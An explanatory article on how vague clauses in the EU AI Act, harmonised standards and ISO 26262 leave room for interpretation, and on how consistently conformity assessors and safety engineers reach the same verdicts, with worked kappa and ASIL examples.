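# Interpretive latitude in AI standards and inconsistency between conformity assessors

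## How do laws, standards and assessors decide whether a product may be sold?

In product safety, interpretive latitude is the range of actions that can each defensibly count as meeting the same clause of a law or standard. Safety rules for AI systems, cars and medical devices contain words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which somebody has to turn into tests, thresholds and evidence before a product goes on sale. Two firms may do this differently, and so may the people who check their work. The concern is that a weak safety argument may be accepted. A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence about a product to the claim that it is safe enough for a stated use, and it is weak when the evidence, even if true, does not support that claim.

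Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a product meets the legal requirements before anyone may sell it. An assessor is any person or body that judges conformity, including employees of the firm that made the product. The European Union's system dates from 1985, when a policy called the New Approach limited legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, according to a document published by the European Ombudsman. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and follows the same plan.

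### One product, from law to sale

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, such as a program that ranks job applicants, among the high-risk uses, meaning those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the Act's duties for such a system fall on the provider, the firm that develops or commissions it and sells it under its own name. Article 15 requires the provider to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not give a figure.

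A harmonised standard should supply a figure, or at least a method for arriving at one. This is a European standard that standards organisations write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the process, which starts when the Commission sends a request to the European standardisation organisations. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee in June 2021, JTC 21, which drafts the AI standards. Its experts apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the AI Act. If it judges that the text reflects the law accurately, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The request for the AI Act covers ten subjects, including accuracy, data quality, human oversight and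 quality management.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the route. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work and leaves the accuracy required of a CV sorter to one of the other standards.

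Meanwhile, the provider tests its program. Suppose it runs the program on 10,000 old applications that recruiters had already graded, and the program agrees with the recruiters on 91% of them. That figure goes into the technical documentation, the file the provider must use to show that its system complies. (The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets smaller firms use a simplified form that outside assessors must accept.) The safety argument is the reasoning that leads from the 91% figure to the conclusion that the program is accurate enough for this employer to rank applicants with. If all 10,000 applications were for sales jobs and the customer is a hospital recruiting nurses, that argument may be weak even if the figure is correct.

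Then somebody judges the file, and for a CV sorter that somebody is the provider. The Act's name for this is internal control: conformity assessment that the provider carries out itself, with no outside assessor. The procedure is short. As set out in RGPD's *Annex VI*, an online copy of the relevant annex, the provider

- verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act;
- examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements;
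- verifies that the design process, and the monitoring it plans for after the sale, are consistent with that documentation.

If the answers are satisfactory, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database, affixes the CE mark and may then sell the system.

If the firm had made an AI safety component for robot-assisted surgery, the file would normally go to a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that an EU member state designates to assess products under certain EU laws. In the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, which the firm checks itself under internal control. If the assessment is favourable, the notified body issues a certificate, and it keeps the quality management system under surveillance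 afterwards.

Either verdict can change. A provider that substantially modifies its system must go through a new assessment, under paragraph 4 of *Article 43* in RGPD's online copy of the Act. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation at the first assessment.

### What the presumption of conformity does

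Manufacturers may use a harmonised standard or another technical solution to show that they meet the law, as the European Commission notes on its page about such standards. Harmonised standards are attractive because they give a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume a product meets the requirements a standard covers if the product meets the standard and the Official Journal cites the standard. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the product has to disprove conformity.

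Article 40, in the online edition *AI Act Documents*, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". For example, a provider that follows EN 18286 in full gains no presumption that its CV sorter is accurate enough. Each harmonised standard for the Act comes with an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements, so a careful reader can look for gaps. There may well be some. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, warns that citation in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers all the necessary aspects.

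The presumption also doesn't settle whether the product meets the standard, so somebody still has to judge that. If a standard calls for "suitable" tests on an "adequate" sample, the judgement is much the same as the one the statute required, and the latitude has only moved from the statute to the standard. There is less latitude where the drafters replaced the adjective with a number or a test method. The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority with good evidence that a product falls short can still act against it.

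### Who judges

Industries differ widely in who assesses a product, as the table shows for three fields. In the AI Act, Annex III lists standalone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists older EU laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts.

| Field | What needs a verdict | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Safety of electronic systems under ISO 26262 | The firm, its customer or a hired assessor |
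| Cars | Vehicle model (type approval) | A national authority |
| Medical devices | Lowest risk class | The manufacturer, for most devices |
| Medical devices | Higher risk classes | A notified body |
| AI Act | Annex III systems other than biometrics | The provider, by internal control |
| AI Act | Annex III biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, depending on the use of standards |
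| AI Act | AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever judges the product under its own law |

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Carmakers commonly write it into contracts with their suppliers, but it is not a harmonised standard and carries no presumption of conformity. Engineers who apply it give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a rating from A to D that sets how strictly they must develop the function concerned. At the strictest level, the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work but may work for the same company. Type approval is a separate process in which a national authority approves a vehicle model for the whole EU. The AI Act barely affects either process because vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I. The European Parliament and Council intend to apply the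 AI requirements to products in that section later, through each industry's own legislation. Their 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same section.

Under *Article 43* of the Act, the assessment route for a standalone system depends on whether it is biometric. The provider of a biometric system, such as one for remote identification, may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", the Commission's substitute for them. Where neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body, though it may generally choose which one. All other Annex III systems go through internal control, so our CV sorter can be sold without an outside assessment even if its provider has applied no standards. Paragraph 6 of the same article allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies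 for these systems too, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

For AI inside a product under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure of the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. A notified body for medical devices can judge the AI as well if the authorities have already checked its independence and competence against certain provisions of the AI Act. It has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act itself. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor when it has applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council kept that option for products with high-risk AI, on condition that the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.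 For these products, and for biometrics, applying a standard can therefore let a firm do without an outside assessor as well as bring the presumption of conformity.

### The AI Act's dates

None of this is compulsory yet for high-risk AI. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the earlier deadline, rewrote Article 113 of the Act. The requirements now apply from

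- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

The reason the European Parliament and Council give in recital 40 is that both the standards and the national authorities were late. They add that guidance and standards must arrive in good time to "reduce the risk of divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules". This implies that they expect readers to interpret the Act differently if they have only its text.

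The postponement also extends an exemption for older products. A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only once its design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A firm that sells its first CV sorter to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling that design without any conformity assessment under the Act. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

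It also means assessors have no track record of judging AI systems under these requirements. The nearest available evidence comes from cars and medical devices, where assessors have worked with similarly open wording for years.

### Agreement and correctness

An assessor's verdict can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently different assessors reach the same result when given the same case. Validity is how correct the result is, whether or not assessors agree on it.

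Suppose three assessors receive the file on the CV sorter, which reports 91% agreement on applications for sales jobs, and must decide whether a hospital may use the program to recruit nurses. If all three pass it, their verdicts are perfectly reliable because they agree, but all are wrong because the file contains no evidence about recruiting nurses. If one assessor notices the mismatch and refuses, the verdicts become less reliable but more valid. In a survey that counted only disagreements, the panel would score worse with the refusal than without it.

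If a file has one correct verdict, disagreement between assessors shows that at least one of them has made a mistake, though agreement doesn't rule out that they all have. When a standard uses a word like "appropriate", the file may not have one correct verdict. Two assessors can then reach different verdicts without either being careless, and the applicant's result depends on which assessor reviews the file.

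### Where interpretation enters

The firm begins interpreting the requirement when it designs its evidence. The provider of the CV sorter chose to measure agreement with recruiters, though it could have measured how well the people the sorter ranked highly later performed in the job. It also chose the 10,000 applications and decided that 91% was enough. With each choice, the provider interpreted "an appropriate level of accuracy" and determined what any later assessor would find in the file.

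The assessor also has latitude in judging the evidence. An assessor can accept the 91% result, ask for a second test on nursing applications, or reject agreement with recruiters as a measure because recruiters have biases of their own. When the assessor is a notified body, someone outside the firm at least checks the firm's interpretation against their own. Under internal control, the provider decides both what evidence is needed and whether it is sufficient, and Annex VI does not require different people within the firm to make the two decisions.

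## What makes a clause open to several readings, and why is it written that way?

Vague adjectives are the most visible source of interpretive latitude, but a clause without them can still leave most of the decision to the firm and its assessor. It might omit a metric or threshold, or fail to define the class of products it covers. It might also require a process but no particular result, or accept any method that is as good as the one it names.

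### Six kinds of open clause

An open qualifier is a word such as "appropriate" that the reader has to turn into a quantity or a yes-or-no test. ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, requires staff to be competent "on the basis of appropriate education, training, or experience". Article 15 of the AI Act also uses an open qualifier, as does the EU's medical device law, which requires "sufficient clinical evidence". If two auditors disagree about whether six months' experience is appropriate, the text contains no rule for deciding which of them is right.

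Other clauses require a measurement without naming the metric. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), an unadopted text on the AI Act's standards, calls for a standard that requires providers "to select, declare, and reliably measure" their own accuracy metrics. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, and treats statistical accuracy as one of several possible metrics. The provider of the CV sorter could report agreement with recruiters, the share of good candidates the program missed, or the gap between its error rates for men and women. All three figures could be correct, and a program that scores better than a rival on one may score worse on another.

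A clause may not set a threshold even when the metric is agreed. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level. Two manufacturers can both count serious injuries per million uses and accept different rates.

Some standards sort functions into classes and set duties for each class, so an unclear boundary between classes makes it unclear which duties apply. Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, give an example from their work as software assessors at Italy's National Research Council. A safety integrity level rates how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has levels 1 to 4, and the European rail software standard EN 50128 adds a level 0. Fusani and Lami found that people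 interpreted level 0 differently, so some systems containing safety-related software were "made as quality-related".

A clause may also impose a process without requiring any particular result. In the Commission's draft, risk management is "a continuous, iterative process" that runs throughout the system's life. A provider can hold every review meeting and keep its risk register up to date, and still accept a risk that another firm would refuse.

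Lastly, a clause may permit an equivalent method. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, has tables of recommended methods for each ASIL. A firm may use a method not in the tables if it explains why the method meets the requirement, and the assessor then has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

One requirement can be open in several of these ways at once. Suppose the provider of the CV sorter could defend any of four metrics, three test samples and three thresholds. That makes 36 possible tests of the same program, and it would pass some and fail others.

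### The standards bodies' own rule

ISO and IEC, the international organisations that publish most of the standards above, prohibit some of this in their drafting rules. The 2021 edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* allows only requirements that someone can objectively verify, and bans subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". CEN and CENELEC use an adapted version of the same rules. ISO/IEC's newer guidance for drafters, *Conformity assessment* (2026), lists comparability of assessment results as one of its five principles.

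The Commission wants much the same. In its draft, it asks for "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance", though only "where applicable", and in the preceding sentence it asks for "an appropriate level of detail". The Commission has since amended the original request, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) call the amendment M/613.

The rule has not eliminated open clauses. Committees do not always follow it, as the ISO 9001 example shows, and a clause that complies with it can still leave plenty of latitude. For example, "The provider shall declare its accuracy metrics" is verifiable because an assessor can check whether the instructions for use list them. But the clause does not cover whether the provider chose a sensible metric, which is harder to judge.

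The rule may even encourage process clauses. The Directives tell drafters not to specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. Suppose a braking function must not fail dangerously more than once in 100 million hours. Running one unit for that long would take more than 11,000 years. The committee can't require a test of the result, but it can require design reviews, documented analyses and independent checks, all of which an assessor can verify.

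That would matter less if a good process reliably produced a safe product. Fusani and Lami asked whether anyone can establish a measurable relationship between the two, and concluded that research had not answered the question. They noted that some of the software standards describe such a measurement as unfeasible.

### Rules, standards and goals

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice, which they call "rules versus standards". In that debate, a "standard" is an open norm, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, whereas a technical standard may consist largely of rules. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers who set a limit of 55 miles per hour decide what is too fast before anyone drives, while a ban on excessive speed leaves a court to decide afterwards.

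Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write than open norms because somebody has to work out the right content in advance, whereas an open norm leaves that work to each person who has to obey or apply it. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice for situations that recur often in much the same form, and open norms for rare or varied ones. For example, if setting an accuracy threshold for CV-sorting systems cost €1 million in research and meetings, and each provider would otherwise spend €20,000 working out its own, the threshold would save money once there were more than 50 providers.

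The AI Act applies the same accuracy clause to hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. No single accuracy figure could suit all three, but separate figures might. In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) argues that the Act's wide scope is an obstacle to precise requirements and that standards should concentrate on particular uses.

Kaplow's comparison also assumes that someone eventually gives the open norm its content. When a court rules that a certain speed was excessive, other drivers can learn from the ruling. Under internal control, the provider judges its own file and need not publish its reasoning, so the next provider has to start again from the text.

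Rules catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A rule requiring 90% agreement with recruiters would have let the hospital's CV sorter through, even though it was tested only on sales applications. A better rule would also specify the test sample, but its drafters would have to foresee the problem.

Safety engineers have a similar debate about prescriptive and goal-based regulation. Penny, Eaton, Bishop and Bloomfield's *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (2001) gives the example of a cliff, where a prescriptive regulation requires a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based one requires that people be prevented from falling over and leaves the means to whoever is responsible for the cliff. The paper argues for goals partly on grounds of responsibility, since a firm that only has to install the rail has done its duty even if people climb over it. Prescriptions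 also tend to be based on past experience, which may not fit a new technology.

When a clause sets a goal, someone has to judge whether the firm has met it. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, but to check that people won't fall, the inspector needs a safety argument and a way to decide whether to believe it. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, cite a later review by Bloomfield and Bishop, which found that such arguments have potential benefits but that it is difficult to gain enough confidence in them.

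Detailed rules may not make assessors more consistent than broad ones do. John and Valerie Braithwaite's *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) compared nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States. It found that Australian inspectors, who worked with 31 broad standards, were more consistent than American inspectors, who had more than 500 specific rules. One explanation was that nobody could check so many rules, so each inspector concentrated on some and neglected others. The two countries also ran their inspections differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

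### Why committees leave clauses open

The simplest reason is that products differ. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) calls the AI Act's high-risk requirements "deliberately abstract" and says technical standards are meant to make them more prescriptive. But the standards have to cover the same range of products as the law. The Commission's draft acknowledges that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose, and calls for them to include at least a range of technical options for the manufacturer to assess. Burges Salmon's *Harmonised standards for the European AI Act*, a law firm's summary of a brief from the Commission's research centre, says the standards should, among other things, be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" and apply across sectors and systems. It is hard for a standard to be both very prescriptive and widely applicable.

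AI methods also change faster than committees can revise a standard. The *ISO/IEC Directives* tell drafters to specify performance rather than design where possible, to leave room for technical development. The Commission's draft asks for standards that reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. A requirement tied to the state of the art can stay current without revision, but two assessors may disagree about whether a two-year-old test method is still good practice.

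The need for consensus also encourages open wording. The Irish Computer Society's *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that the many kinds of stakeholder involved have struggled to agree on foundational issues. The committee has also been short of time, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. If a software vendor wants a threshold of 85% and a consumer group wants 95%, both may accept "appropriate". The committee can then publish, leaving the disagreement to the people who apply the standard.

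Who sits on the committee affects which wording ends up in the standard. In the working groups that Fusani and Lami knew, most members came from vendors, service providers and system integrators, and none represented end users. These groups had different views of acceptable risk. Gornet, who interviewed experts on the AI Act's drafting committee, found that large companies can send teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part.

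Some of the choices are political. An accuracy threshold for a CV sorter determines how many suitable applicants an employer may turn away by mistake in return for faster hiring. Engineers have no special authority to make that trade-off, and a standards committee may reasonably decline to make it. Gornet concludes that standards organisations are "playing it safe" by keeping their texts general, which leaves the standards too imprecise to turn principles into working measures. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objects that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to standards organisations.

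Both criticisms can be right. If Parliament leaves the trade-off to the committee and the committee leaves it to the provider, the provider still has to choose a number. It may well present that choice as technical, in a file that rejected applicants will never see. This is a stronger objection to open clauses than their cost, because a firm can pay for legal advice but an applicant cannot contest an undisclosed trade-off.

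### What practitioners report

Fusani and Lami list six problems from their assessments and attribute three of them to the quality of the standards themselves. The first is the confusion over level 0. The second is a risk of inconsistency between the parts of a new rail standard, which delayed its development. The third is that ambiguities and gaps in the software part of ISO 26262 created a "risk of much variability in conformance determination". Among the other three problems is a conflict over how to use IEC 61508, which left a large European infrastructure project stuck.

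They also report that because the standards allow some freedom in the choice of techniques, outside evaluators develop their own ways of interpreting conformity, which can confuse suppliers and the firms that buy from them. They add that engineers often write the required documents late, "to show to inspectors", so the firm pays for paperwork that did not guide the design.

The catalogue shows that these problems occur, but not how often. The cases come from one evaluation centre's experience, and confidentiality agreements limited each description to a line or two. None of the cases involved a product that was declared conformant and then proved unfit for safe use, except a failed train project, whose failure the catalogue attributes partly to a lack of management guidance in EN 50128.

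Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed safety practitioners, whom they recruited through online groups, mailing lists and personal contacts between July and September 2017. They received 124 full or partial responses. They asked how far various constraints harmed safety work. Inexperienced safety engineers and erroneous hazard analyses received the most high-impact ratings. Vague safety standards came last, but a majority still rated their negative impact as medium or high.

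The low ranking is some evidence that vague wording is not the main problem in safety engineering. It is weaker evidence about consistency between assessors, because the question was about harm to safety activities and most practitioners rarely see two assessors judge the same file. The categories may also overlap, since an unclear standard could contribute to an erroneous hazard analysis. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical of the profession.

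In every application domain the survey covered, at least half of respondents thought the available standards and methods were only slightly adequate or not adequate for ensuring safety. For safety decisions, respondents most valued expert opinion, experience from earlier projects and case reports. If experts fill the gaps in standards from their own experience, people with different experience may well fill them differently.

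### Measuring disagreement

To find out how much assessors differ, a researcher can give them the same files and compare the verdicts. Suppose two assessors each judge 100 files, with these results:

| | Assessor B passes | Assessor B fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assessor A passes | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Assessor A fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 83 passes and 3 failures, so their raw agreement is 86%. That is only slightly higher than the agreement expected by chance. If two assessors each passed 90% of files at random, both would pass a file 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time.

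Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch (1977), 0.22 counts as "fair", though they acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary.

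Assessor B passes 7 of the 10 files that assessor A fails. Although the two agree 86% of the time, a firm whose product failed with A would therefore have had a good chance of passing with B.

Kappa, however, depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If each assessor passed 50 of the 100 files, with 43 passes and 43 failures in common, raw agreement would still be 86% but kappa would be 0.72. A low kappa in a field where nearly everything passes is therefore hard to compare with a higher one from a field where half the files fail. Reporting agreement on each verdict separately helps. In the table, 166 of the 180 pass verdicts match the other assessor's (92%), but only 6 of the 20 fail verdicts do (30%).

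This kappa is uncertain because it comes from only 100 files with very few failures. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.50, so the true value could be anywhere from near zero to moderate. For ordered ratings such as ASILs, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between A and D as worse than one between A and B.

These figures don't show why the assessors disagreed. One of them may have overlooked a page, or they may have interpreted "sufficient" differently. A researcher can begin to distinguish these causes by giving each assessor some of the same files again a few months later. Assessors who often contradict their own earlier verdicts are probably being inconsistent or careless. If they repeat their own verdicts but still disagree with each other, the cause is more likely a stable difference in interpretation.

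## Do experts who apply the automotive safety standard reach the same risk rating?

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 must give each hazard one of five risk ratings, so disagreements between them are easy to see. Few studies have compared raters. The most direct one found that practitioners' ratings of the same hazard differed by up to three levels. Agreement seems to be much better when raters have trained together and the scenario specifies details such as speeds and distances.

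### How three judgements become one rating

Early in development, engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, such as a car accelerating without a command, and consider each malfunction in different driving situations. They then judge how bad the injuries could be (severity), how often the driving situation arises (exposure) and how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm (controllability). *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) lists the classes in the standard's 2011 edition, which are roughly as follows.

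| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
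| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

A second table converts the three classes into either an ASIL or QM. QM stands for quality management and means that ISO 26262 adds no requirements of its own.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
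| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the table is equivalent to adding S, E and C. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives ASIL B, 9 gives ASIL C and 10 gives ASIL D. A sum of 6 or less gives no ASIL, and neither does any combination that includes a zero.

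A difference of one class in any input therefore moves an ASIL by one level, except that a drop to zero can move it further. For example, S3, E4 and C1 give ASIL B, but changing C1 to C0 gives QM. Of the 36 combinations in the table, 18 give QM and one gives ASIL D.

Adding the classes treats them as quantities, although they are only ranks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses this difficulty among others. Moving from E3 to E4 raises the rating by one level and can mean that a situation occurs several hundred times a year instead of a dozen. Moving from C2 to C3 also raises the rating by one level, but can mean only that 89% of drivers cope instead of 91%.

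The same paper raises the question of where the border lies between "a few times a year" and "once a month or more". If a driver encounters icy roads eight times a year, an engineer could defend either E2 or E3. The rating also depends on whether the engineer has Norway or Spain in mind.

Germany's car industry association has published a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes based on statistics. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) states that even with such data, raters differ from one another and from their own earlier ratings, and treats this as a reason to choose the more pessimistic class.

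### What a higher rating costs

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262, and the ASIL affects how strongly the standard recommends each one. For example, one method for testing individual software units is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors to see how the software handles them. The standard recommends this for ASIL A to C and highly recommends it for D. It highly recommends back-to-back tests, which compare the finished code with the model it implements, from ASIL C upward.

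Khastgir and colleagues note that back-to-back testing adds considerable cost, and that carmakers and suppliers always face pressure towards lower ratings to save money. They think this bias sometimes makes ratings inconsistent. This can happen without dishonesty, because when an engineer could defend either C2 or C3, the firm has a financial reason to prefer C2.

### Why a driving test may not settle the class

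Controllability looks like the easiest of the three inputs to measure, because its classes have percentages. Suppose a lane-keeping function could pull the steering wheel the wrong way at motorway speed. The engineers agree on S3, since a crash could kill, and on E4, since the car drives at that speed on most trips. The rating is then ASIL C if at least 90% of drivers would correct the steering in time (class C2), and ASIL D if fewer would (class C3).

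The firm tests 20 ordinary drivers in a simulator, the minimum for such a test in an industry code of practice, and 18 of them cope. That is exactly 90%, so one engineer chooses C2. Another chooses C3 because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the true share could easily be below 90%. Both have read the standard correctly. It sets the threshold at 90%, but its classes include no rule for how sure the firm must be that the true share reaches it.

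A better result of 19 successes would not have helped much, because the interval would run from about 75% to 99.9%, which is compatible with C1, C2 and C3, and so with ASIL B, C and D. A firm that wanted 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers cope would need to test 29 drivers and see all of them succeed. It would need 299 successes out of 299 to show the 99% that C1 requires with the same confidence.

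Firms therefore often rely on expert judgement. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015), a study from Munich, tested 15 specialists in controllability assessment and 49 ordinary drivers in seven simulated scenarios of partially automated driving. Both groups rated how critical each situation was and how confident they were in their judgement. The study also examined retest reliability, meaning whether the experts gave the same ratings when they repeated the assessment.

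The comparison with ordinary drivers does little to show whether the experts were right, because their impressions of danger are also judgements, and a scenario can feel critical to a driver even if nearly everyone would get through it safely.

### Twelve practitioners and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues tested the whole rating process in a workshop with 12 practitioners from Europe and North America. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and the other four engineers applied safety principles in their development work. Most worked for suppliers, two for carmakers and one in research.

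The participants rated a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. It had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver. The researchers described two hazardous events: the pod travels into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod brakes when it should not. The participants were to assume that ISO 26262, which is for ordinary road vehicles, applied to the pod.

The practitioners worked in three groups of four, and each group had to agree on its ratings. They rated the same two events in each of four 25-minute rounds. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the same moderator at each table. Before the third round, the researchers handed out a set of rules for rating severity and controllability and told participants to apply them without questioning whether they were valid.

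| Round | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | C, C, QM | A, A, QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

Only one of these eight sets of ratings was unanimous. The widest gap came in round two, when two groups rated the collision ASIL C, the standard's second-strictest level, and the third rated it QM, which means that none of the standard's requirements apply.

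All three groups had rated the severity of the possible injuries S3 in that round. With S3, exposure and controllability must add up to 6 to reach ASIL C, for example E4 and C2. To reach QM, they must add up to 3 at most, or one of them must be zero. The groups were therefore far apart on how often the situation arises, whether anyone could avoid the harm, or both. Under the standard, exposure is how often a pod would be in a situation where a failure is dangerous. A group could arrive at a low exposure class by estimating how often a pod would hit somebody instead.

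The QM rating differed from the others and was probably also wrong. The researchers and an independent set of experts had expected the exposure to be E4, which is plausible for a pod that travels among pedestrians. With S3 and E4, the rating can be QM only if controllability is C0, which would mean that people can generally avoid a vehicle that has no driver and no steering wheel. That is hard to believe, although the experiment had no official correct answer.

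### What the rules changed

The severity rules were tables based on the type of obstacle, the pod's speed and the speed of the other party. For a pod travelling faster than 16 km/h, the rating was S2 if a pedestrian was moving at less than 2 km/h and S3 if the pedestrian was moving at up to 6 km/h. The event description included neither speed, so each group had to assume both. In round two, just before the groups used the rules, all three had rated the collision S3. With the rules, two groups chose S2 and one chose S3, in both rounds that used them. The researchers attributed this drop in agreement to the different assumptions each group made about the pod and the hazard.

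Controllability ratings for both events varied more with the rules than without them. The researchers suggest that participants interpreted the rules differently. They provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than ratings for either of the other inputs.

In the last round, all three groups rated unintended braking ASIL A, but one group rated its severity higher than the other two did. That group must have chosen a lower class for exposure or controllability to end up with the same sum. If the firm later made the pod easier to control, the groups' reasoning could lead to different ratings again.

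Some entries in the rules are also odd. When a pod has strong brakes, is less than 6 metres from the obstacle and is under a second from collision, the controllability table gives it a worse class below 11 km/h (C2) than at 11 to 16 km/h (C1). Groups that applied this entry faithfully would agree with each other, but it is hard to see why the slower pod should be harder to control. Khastgir and colleagues say they had not focused on the validity of the rules and planned to establish it later.

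All three groups said that the ratings had depended on who took part. One group attributed this to experience and training, and another to culture, since participants from different countries saw severity and exposure differently. Two groups thought the rules made the process more objective, but the third disagreed because the rules were open to interpretation. The researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop, and participants made their own assumptions about missing factors, such as whether a collision was head-on.

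The researchers see signs of convergence in the results, but the workshop was too small to show whether the rules helped. Each round produced only three ratings per event, and they came from the same 12 people, who had discussed the same events in every earlier round. The participants could have converged on ASIL A through repetition alone, and there was no comparison group that worked for four rounds without rules. A real assessment would also take longer than 25 minutes and start from a fuller description of the vehicle. The workshop did show that experienced practitioners can give the same event ratings as far apart as QM and ASIL C, but it would take a much larger study to find out how often this happens in ordinary projects.

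### Better agreement on detailed scenarios

A more recent set of ratings shows much higher agreement. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 risk assessments of unintended drive force, where the car pushes forward without a command, collected from industrial car projects. Each case specifies details such as the road layout, the weather, the speeds and the position of other road users. After a calibration phase covering the definitions and difficult examples, two functional safety engineers reviewed every case independently. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

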